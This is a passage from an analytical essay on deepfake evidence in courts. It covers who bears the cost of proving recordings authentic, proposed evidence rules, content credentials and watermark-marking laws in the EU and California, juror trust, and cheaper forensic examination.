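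Companies also have better records. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) explains that Canadian law presumes an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator, told Mach that many deepfakes could easily meet that standard. A company with a well-run server can meet it with a statement from its system administrator, though a working server stores a fake as accurately as a real recording. The worker with a file on her phone may not know how to show that the phone was working properly.

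A platform may also be the only party that knows what its logs contain. If the husband thinks a voice-cloning service made the message, he can ask the company to search its accounts, but he can't search them himself. He may have to pay for the company's work, because Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 45 requires courts to protect nonparties from significant expense in answering a subpoena. A narrow request helps both him and the company, since searching three weeks of logs for one audio fingerprint should cost far less than producing the records of every account in the county.

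When the platform is a party, the user should start by asking for a list of the logs it keeps and for how long. Seema Misra's repeated requests for Horizon data show what can go wrong when only the other side has the records and knows what to ask for. For AI output offered as evidence, the draft note to Rule 707 in Furman's report suggests giving opponents access through "meaningfully available research licenses," but a license is useful only to someone who can also pay an expert to run the tests.

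### A cloned threat in family court

The parties may be most unequal in family court. Grimm told Everlaw that a third of people in domestic relations cases have no lawyer. They may come before a judge with a text or recording on a phone and not know how to preserve it.

Judge Schlegel, who played lawyers a fake threat in his own voice, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with cheap software. They have been together for over 30 years, so she has plenty of recordings of him. She could take a fake threat to any courthouse in the country, he said. "The judge will sign that restraining order," and he would then lose his house, his guns and his pets. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included the NBC News article in its agenda book.

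Schlegel predicts, but has not shown, that judges would sign every time. A judge can often issue a temporary order before hearing from the other side. Judges might sign because refusing could get someone killed if the threat is real, while a mistaken order can end at the full hearing a few weeks later. During those weeks, though, a man who has to find somewhere else to live may also have to find an expert.

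Judge Yew of California thinks fakes are more common than reports suggest and that forged audio could easily lead to a protective order. She worries that deepfakes will shift the burden of proof without anyone deciding that it should shift. A defendant might have to show that a video is fake and that he did not do what it depicts. "Are we now having to prove the negative?" she asked in a Law360 interview that the committee also excerpted.

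The husband can't directly prove that he never threatened his wife, but he can prove other things that make it unlikely. Many phone companies let customers download a list of their calls at no charge, and a list with no call that night is a useful start. An employer's time sheet might show that he was on a noisy factory floor when the quiet message was recorded. If the message is genuine, the wife can look for equally cheap evidence, such as a screenshot of the voicemail entry or a text to a friend the next morning. Court staff could give both of them a one-page checklist when they file or receive the papers, since neither is likely to know that phone records disappear.

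Cheap evidence won't settle every case. Kellner gives the example of a photograph of bruises in a family case and asks who will pay an expert to analyze it. If the photograph is the only evidence and both parties are poor, at present often nobody will pay for the analysis.

### Credentials and people with old phones

Content credentials could reduce these inequalities if they came with every phone. For now they mainly help people with recent, expensive devices and institutions that can afford to sign their records. A landlord and a tenant might both have genuine video of the same argument, but the landlord's new security camera signs every clip with a certificate that a judge can check, while the tenant's six-year-old phone doesn't.

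One article in the committee's agenda book suggests that courts could require recording equipment to add cryptographic signatures. That would be reasonable for police body cameras, which an agency buys in bulk and can replace on a schedule. But it would be unfair to require signatures before admitting a bystander's video, because the bystander did not choose a phone with a future trial in mind.

Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, argues that the absence of a credential is "ordinarily neutral" at the International Criminal Court, which tries people accused of war crimes, genocide and similar offenses. Much of the court's video evidence comes from witnesses and victims with ordinary phones, often after messaging apps have stripped out the metadata. A missing credential could count against a video if the device should have produced one and somebody seems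 to have removed it. But it would mean nothing for the 2017 social media videos of alleged executions in Libya that the court relied on when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli.

Dashti proposes three stages. First, the party offering a recording explains where it came from and how it was preserved, in as much detail as its importance justifies. That party must also disclose any credential, watermark or AI editing it knows about, but need not run every exhibit through a detector. Second, the objector must give a concrete reason for doubt, such as a missing original or a label that contradicts the witness. Third, the judges respond in proportion to the doubt. They might order disclosure, put questions to an expert, give the recording less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

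At the second stage, an objector needs only to identify a reason for the objection, while the American draft requires evidence from which a jury could find fabrication. Dashti would lower the threshold further when the other side or a platform holds the relevant files, so that it does not become "a shield for information asymmetry." Martinez would have a much better chance under this approach, because the judges would consider letting him inspect the material before rejecting his objection as too vague.

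The threshold is lower partly because the court's founding treaty forbids placing any "onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti argues that asking for a reason does not violate this rule, and compares it to the court's existing requirement that defendants give notice of an alibi, which they do not have to prove. The comparison is persuasive as long as the accused can find a reason at little expense. Dashti acknowledges that if judges began to expect an expert's report at the second stage, they would come close to what the treaty forbids.

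A lower threshold also allows more weak objections. That is easier to tolerate at a court where professional judges decide the facts and can respond by asking for a document. It would be riskier under the American draft, where a successful challenge can exclude the recording. No chamber of the court has yet ruled on a fully developed claim that evidence is synthetic, so the proposal remains untested.

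### What defenders, prosecutors and companies want

Groups' positions on the draft rules mostly match the costs they expect to bear. Federal defenders support both Rule 901(c) and Rule 707. Their clients often can't afford to test the recordings and software results used against them, so a rule that makes the prosecution prove more saves them money and protects them from error. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, also urged the committee to write a deepfake rule. It warned that someone could alter surveillance footage to show an innocent person at a crime scene, and compared this to planting drugs.

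The Justice Department opposed publishing Rule 901(c) and cast the only vote against releasing Rule 707 for comment. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Department later sent a critical 13-page letter about Rule 707. If a new requirement added just four hours of work to each of 10,000 Department cases, the total would be 40,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 20 people. The Department's concern about workload is legitimate, but defenders would also have extra work in each case, and they have fewer people to do it.

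Corporate litigants offer security footage as evidence and also defend themselves against recordings made by workers and customers. LCJ called for workable rules and asked the committee to consider whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when no expert is there to answer questions. That concern is reasonable for individuals too, but requiring an expert every time would hurt them more than corporations.

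### Ways to share the cost

Delfino mainly proposes that the party who introduces a deepfake, or alleges that evidence is one, should normally pay first for the analysis and any hearing. If that party shows both financial hardship and a good-faith basis for the claim, Delfino would let a judge shift the cost to the other side or appoint a neutral expert at the court's expense.

The first half of this rule is hard to apply, because at first nobody knows whether the wife has introduced a deepfake. In practice, the person alleging one would usually pay, which would discourage false objections. In the earlier example, a man who had really left the message would have to pay $5,000 for a 10 percent chance of getting it excluded, instead of nothing for a 46 percent chance. But a rich man might still think it worth the money, and without the hardship exception, 8 of the 20 people facing fakes could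 not afford to object.

The exception is therefore the most important part of the proposal, and judges should not interpret good faith to require an expert. The husband's call list and the cloning receipt should be enough to show good faith. Gizmodo described a version of the proposal in which the other party pays if the accuser can't. That doesn't help when the other party is a wife who can't pay either, so the option of using public money is important.

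Courts already have some power to shift the cost of experts between parties. Under Federal Rule 706, a judge can appoint a neutral expert and, in most civil cases, decide what share each party pays and when. Delfino reports that judges usually split the fee and rarely excuse a party from paying because of hardship, though the rule would allow a judge to make a company pay the whole fee at first. The winner can also recover a court-appointed expert's fee as a cost of the case, but not the fee of an expert it hired itself. Delfino proposes that Congress extend recovery to privately hired experts on AI evidence, and that states copy a California family law that lets judges divide legal costs according to need.

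Another existing rule, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(c)(2), discourages groundless denials without charging anyone in advance. If a party to a federal civil case refuses a request to admit that a recording is genuine, and the other side then proves that it is, the party that refused must generally pay the reasonable expenses of proving it, unless it had good reason to think the denial might succeed. Courts have sometimes included expert fees in those expenses. The rule works best against companies, because a person with no money can't pay even if a judge orders it.

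A shared laboratory would help people who could never pay an expert or recover the fee from the other side. If a state spent $300,000 a year on two examiners and their equipment, each dispute would cost $5,000 at 60 disputes a year, the same as a private examination, and $1,000 at 300. The judge in *Mendones* could have sent the remaining suspect exhibits to such a laboratory.

A single neutral expert costs less than two opposing ones, but mistakes are less likely to be caught. The laboratory should therefore give both sides its notes and a copy of the data, with private material removed, and answer their questions in writing. It should begin with the cheapest check that could settle the dispute. In the wife's case, that check is a request for call records from two phone companies, and an examiner should not open either phone until the records arrive.

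## What happens to each approach as fakes improve and multiply

Some methods of authentication weaken as fakes improve, but others are mainly at risk of being overloaded as fakes, or challenges to evidence, multiply. Phone company records show whether a call took place, so they would help a court however good the cloned voice was. But somebody has to request and read those records, and a laboratory with two examiners can open only a limited number of phones.

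### What a flawless fake defeats

People may already be unable to detect many fakes, since the 1,783 adults who tried to sort real from synthetic material did slightly worse than chance. Making a fake that software can't detect is harder, because a detector can use differences that nobody can hear. The table covers the case where people can no longer notice anything wrong and the traces that software can detect are fading.

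| Method | What it relies on | Effect of a flawless fake | Work for each extra dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or jury looking and listening | Flaws people notice | Useless | Minutes |
| Witness who knows the voice | Flaws people notice | Useless against a clone | An hour or so in court |
| Witness who was there | Memory of the event | Little, unless the change is small | An hour or so in court |
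| Detector | Statistical traces | Gets weaker | Seconds for a score, hours to defend it |
| Device examination | Records around the file | Little | About 15 hours |
| Phone company's records | Records the forger doesn't control | None | A subpoena and a search |
| Content credential | A secret key and sound hardware | Little | Seconds, plus hours if someone disputes it |
| Watermark | A cooperating AI company and a protected decoder | None, if the company marked the fake | Seconds, plus hours if someone disputes it |

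The methods in the last four rows mostly fail for reasons unrelated to how good the fake is. A phone company may delete its records, for example, or a forger may choose a generator that adds no watermark. Forgers can also try to remove a watermark. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, a tool presented at a security conference in August 2026 that strips watermarks from AI-generated images.

Methods that depend on secret keys can also fail for many recordings at once. Someone who fakes the records on one phone has to start again on the next, but Nikon's flaw affected every camera in its authenticity service. A court that relied on credentials alone could lose its basis for trusting thousands of pictures in a day.

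### More fakes, or just more challenges

Suppose 1,000 recordings include 20 fakes, and opponents challenge all 20 along with 30 genuine recordings. At 15 hours each, examining the 50 disputed recordings takes 750 hours, or 37.5 hours per fake. If denial becomes a habit and opponents challenge 480 genuine recordings along with the 20 fakes, the examinations take 7,500 hours, or 375 hours per fake. If 200 of the recordings are fake instead, and opponents challenge all of those along with 300 genuine ones, the examinations still take 7,500 hours, but only 37.5 hours per fake.

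The laboratory would be equally busy in the last two cases, but the money would be much better spent in the second. Courts should therefore record how challenges end as well as how many there are. A rule that requires some evidence before an examination helps most when the growth in challenges comes from groundless denials.

Even modest growth in disputes can cause long delays. If two examiners can handle 300 disputes a year and 360 arrive each year, 120 are waiting after two years. A new case then waits nearly five months, which is far too long for a protective-order hearing.

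Insurers may have seen the growth in fakes earlier than courts. According to Lars Daniel's Forbes article in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agenda book, the British loss adjuster McLarens reported a 300 percent rise in suspected fake documents in early 2023. Allianz warned of a threefold jump in manipulated images, video and documents. Some of these fakes were probably made by hand, and adjusters find more once they start looking. Still, faking an insurance claim takes much the same skill as faking a court exhibit.

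Volume also limits fingerprint databases. Daniel points out that such databases work for abuse images because people share the same file thousands of times, whereas every AI prompt can produce a new picture. An AI company could fingerprint its own output instead of having to find the fakes, but false matches would accumulate. Suppose it makes 100 million pictures a day and an unrelated picture has a one in 10 billion chance of matching any given entry. After a year the database would hold 36.5 billion entries, and a genuine photograph would match three or four of them by accident on average, so the company would need longer fingerprints.

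### What a missing credential would mean

Checking a signature takes so little work that it could become the first step in every dispute. The result's usefulness to the court depends on coverage, the share of genuine recordings that reach court with a valid credential.

If *g* is the share of authentic recordings with a valid credential and *f* is the share of fakes with one, a valid credential multiplies the odds that a recording is authentic by *g*/*f*. The lack of a valid credential multiplies the odds that the recording is fake by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *g*).

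If 5 percent of genuine items (*g*) and 0.1 percent of fakes (*f*) carry a valid credential, a valid credential favors authenticity by 50 to 1, but a missing one multiplies the odds of fakery by only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. If *g* rises to 90 percent and *f* stays the same, a valid credential favors authenticity by 900 to 1, and a missing one multiplies the odds of fakery by about 10.

Even with a factor of 10, most unsigned recordings can be genuine if fakes are rare. If 20 of 1,000 recordings were fake, 90 percent coverage would leave 98 genuine recordings and nearly all the fakes without credentials, so only about 17 percent of the unsigned recordings would be fake. A court that excluded all unsigned recordings would lose roughly five genuine ones for every fake it kept out.

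The next table shows what happens if forgers obtain valid credentials more often, for example by photographing a screen.

| Fakes with a valid credential | 5% coverage: valid credential favors authenticity by | 5% coverage: missing one multiplies odds of fakery by | 90% coverage: valid credential favors authenticity by | 90% coverage: missing one multiplies odds of fakery by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
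| 0.1% | 50 | 1.05 | 900 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 5 | 1.04 | 90 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.00 | 18 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The value of a valid credential depends heavily on how many forgers have one. At 90 percent coverage, that value drops from 900 to 9 as *f* rises from 0.1 to 10 percent, while the effect of a missing credential hardly changes. At 5 percent coverage, a valid credential could even count against a recording. If 10 percent of forgers and only 5 percent of honest people had credentials, a valid one would double the odds that the recording was fake.

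The 0.1 percent figure is plausible while few forgers have reason to bother with credentials, but it would probably be far too low once judges started relying on credentials. The calculation also assumes that the credential is independent of the other evidence and that the two shares apply to recordings like the one in dispute.

That last assumption is often false because coverage varies widely between devices. Suppose the wife offers the original picture of the smashed door and says it came from a phone that signs by default. If 99 percent of genuine originals from that model have valid credentials, a missing one multiplies the odds of fakery by about 100. But if her phone is too old to sign anything, a missing credential has essentially no bearing on whether the picture is fake, even if 90 percent of other people's recordings are signed.

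A forger can explain a fake's missing credential by claiming that the file came from an old phone or that a messaging app removed the credential. The judge can ask to see the phone or the original message, which brings the dispute back to court procedure.

### Which devices sign, and which platforms keep the signature

Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photographs from their built-in camera app by default. Samsung's Galaxy S25, also from 2025, attached credentials only to pictures that its AI tools had made or changed. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined C2PA or related efforts, according to Daniel, but a manufacturer can join without making every camera sign every picture. Nikon photographers, for instance, had to install a certificate before using the company's service.

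Most photographs offered as evidence still have no credential, so an estimate that 5 percent have one may be too high. The share is presumably even lower for audio.

Many signed pictures also lose their credentials before they reach court, for example when a platform re-encodes them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a credentialed AI-generated video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The test used one video, and practice has since changed. In May 2026 YouTube began automatically labeling synthetic videos that it detects when the uploader has not disclosed them.

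A label is less useful to a court than the credential it is based on. A platform can read a file's credential, put a label on the page, and then let people download a copy without the credential. An examiner who receives only that copy can't check who signed the original.

### Marking laws in Europe and California

Two sets of laws could raise coverage, although neither was written mainly for courts.

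| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | EU: new AI generators must mark their output. California: large AI providers must include a hidden disclosure |
| September 30, 2026 | California extends its duty to smaller providers |
| December 2, 2026 | EU: generators already on the market before August 2 must comply |
| January 1, 2027 | California: large platforms must detect and display provenance data |
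| January 1, 2028 | California: duties begin for makers of new cameras, phones and recorders |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the amendment gave existing generators a short grace period but kept the August date for new ones. The grace period, set out in the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, ended three days before this was written, so it is too early to see how well companies comply.

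The marking duty applies to AI systems, so it does not require ordinary cameras to sign genuine pictures. The EU's code of practice on how to mark content is voluntary.

California's legislature went further, planning to mark AI output as fake, mark much genuine content as real, and show both labels online, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The first duties were due in January 2026, but the legislature's 2025 amendment, also titled *California AI Transparency Act*, delayed them to August and added later duties for platforms and device makers.

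Weeks after the law took effect, California amended it again. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users and the requirement to offer users a visible label. The bill's author had warned that people may assume unlabeled content is authentic, and that some hidden marks cannot yet withstand compression or deliberate forgery. SB 1000 still requires hidden disclosures to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove," to the extent technically feasible.

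For evidence, the duties on platforms and devices matter more than the marks on AI output. Under the 2025 amendment, platforms must let users inspect provenance data and may not knowingly strip it. New recording devices must embed a hidden disclosure by default. Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), a messaging service is a platform if it has enough users and allows messages to more than 100 people at once. The text excludes telecommunications services, so a phone company can still deliver voicemails with no provenance data.

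The wife couldn't sue a platform under this law for stripping her picture's credential, either, because only state authorities can enforce it (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

Coverage will rise slowly even if everyone complies. Suppose people replace a quarter of their phones each year, and every replacement from 2028 signs recordings by default. Half of all phones would then sign by the end of 2029, and all of them by the end of 2031. If 40 percent of signed recordings reach court with their credentials intact, coverage would be 20 percent in 2029 and 40 percent in 2031. A missing credential would then multiply the odds that a recording is fake by only 1.25 in 2029 and 1.67 in 2031. The transition will probably take longer, because the duty covers devices first produced from 2028 and shops will still be selling older ones.

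Laws that require marks in AI output should help sooner, particularly against careless forgers. An angry spouse who uses a popular voice-cloning service may unknowingly leave a mark in the fake. A careful forger can avoid the mark by running an open model at home, so these laws help more with the volume of fakes than with the best ones.

### Will jurors learn to distrust recordings?

If few genuine recordings have credentials, jurors may come to trust recordings less. Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, bases his case against a new deepfake rule on that adjustment. He argues that people start with a rough idea of how often a kind of evidence is forged, which depends partly on how hard it is to forge. They accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare, but they examine testimony closely because anyone can lie.

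These expectations have changed before. Printed letterhead was once harder to fake than handwriting because printing equipment was expensive, but cheap color printers made it easier to fake. Cheng expects the same to happen with recordings, so that people will trust a recording only as much as they trust its source.

Cheng thinks deepfakes could return courts to an older way of handling photographs, unless detectors keep up or manufacturers put cryptographic markers in the pictures their phones take. Courts first treated a photograph as an illustration of a witness's testimony, much like a diagram, and the witness had to confirm that it was accurate. With surveillance cameras, often nobody had seen the event, so courts adopted the "silent witness" theory for footage.

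The older approach works well for the picture of the smashed door, because the wife saw the door and can say whether the picture is accurate. It works badly for the voicemail, because she didn't see her husband leave it, and for security footage that nobody watched being recorded.

Capra objects that jurors would be slow to adjust and would then distrust real and fake recordings alike. He also asks in the agenda book why the draft rule would stop being useful once they had adjusted, since courts would still need to tell the two apart. He calls Cheng's position "nihilistic" because it would let parties routinely dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

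That last criticism is too harsh, since Cheng expects jurors to weigh the source, other evidence and expert testimony. But research suggests that learning to distrust fakes is harder than he implies. *Deepfakes in Court* cites a 2022 study of the "continued influence effect," in which false information stays in memory after a correction and competes with it. A 2020 study found that corrections work less well when the false information seemed to come from a credible source, as it would when a sincere wife plays a cloned message.

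Knowing that fakes are present can help people spot them, at least in some fields. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which seventeen radiologists looked at real and synthetic X-rays. Before learning the purpose of the study, 41 percent noticed that some images were AI-generated. Once the radiologists knew, they classified 75 percent of the images in that set correctly. But these were specialists looking at images from an older generator.

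Relying on the source also brings back a problem that recordings had helped to solve. Cheng notes that distrust of police testimony led to widespread use of body cameras. Similarly, a tenant whom jurors were inclined to disbelieve could once show them a video of the landlord's conduct. If jurors trust the video only as far as they trust the tenant, it no longer helps the people who most needed it. Cheng acknowledges that disfavored groups may struggle to be believed but thinks that evidence law can do little about polarization. It can still help with this problem by giving the tenant a way to get records from someone the jury does trust.

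Cheng is probably right that jurors will become more skeptical, but Capra has the better argument about the rule.

### Records that one forger made together

Both the judge's checks and Cheng's source-based trust depend on corroboration, which forgers can also fake. According to Wu and colleagues, image generators that keep people consistent across pictures can now also produce readable notices and screenshots. Agreement among pictures proves little if they were all generated from the same reference images.

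Fraudsters already combine different kinds of fakes. Wu and colleagues report a scheme against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram that used executives' cloned voices together with impersonated message threads. In Hong Kong, a company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, everyone else was fake.

Suppose the wife's message comes with a matching text, a receipt and a calendar entry. If a forger has a one in ten chance of getting each right, independently of the others, all three match in one fake out of 1,000. If one AI agent makes all three from the same plan and gets either all of them right or none, still with a one in ten chance, they match in one fake out of ten, and three records are no better evidence than one. The judge should ask who controlled each record before counting how many agree.

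Phone companies' records are harder to fake, but a dishonest employee could change them, and better AI agents will probably make it easier for outsiders to break in.

A phone company could make later changes to its call records detectable with ordinary hashes. It would hash every record, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one value remained. It would publish that value every day. A billion records need 30 rounds, since 2<sup>30</sup> is about 1.07 billion, so the company could later prove that a call was on the list by supplying 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. If it sorted the records first, it could also prove that a call was not on the list by showing that the records on either side of where it would have been were neighbors.

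If somebody broke in a month later and added or removed a call, the records would no longer match the hash the company had published. Publishing the hash would not expose a false record that was already there, or show who was speaking on a real call. But it requires no secret key or new phones, and it would protect people whose devices don't sign anything.

### Could AI make the examiner cheaper?

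AI helps forgers, but it could also help examiners. Much of a phone examination consists of searching databases, lining up timestamps and looking for gaps, which AI agents can do quickly. A person still has to collect the phone properly, confirm the important findings and answer questions under oath.

Suppose a 15-hour examination includes nine hours of searching and drafting and six hours of work that only a person can do. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 6.9 hours. At $300 an hour, the bill drops from $4,500 to $2,070. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the bill would drop only another $270, because the six human hours remain. The two examiners who handled 300 disputes a year could handle about 650, which would be enough to clear a moderate backlog but not to keep up with a tenfold increase in disputes.

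Those savings also depend on the court accepting the work. A Legal Intelligencer article in the agenda book favors manual analysis of metadata and raw file data over AI detectors because its results are easier to reproduce. An examiner can get most of the savings and most of the reproducibility by using the AI to find a suspicious database entry and then checking the entry by hand. The report can cite the original data, and the opposing expert can examine the same entry without trusting the AI. If the examiner only repeats the AI's conclusion, the other side will have to test the AI as well, which could cost more than the search saved.

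Cheaper examinations would help people like the husband, who might be able to afford $2,000 but not $4,500. They would also make it cheaper for a forger to test a fake phone, so a court would still have good reason to subpoena the phone companies' records even if examinations were free.
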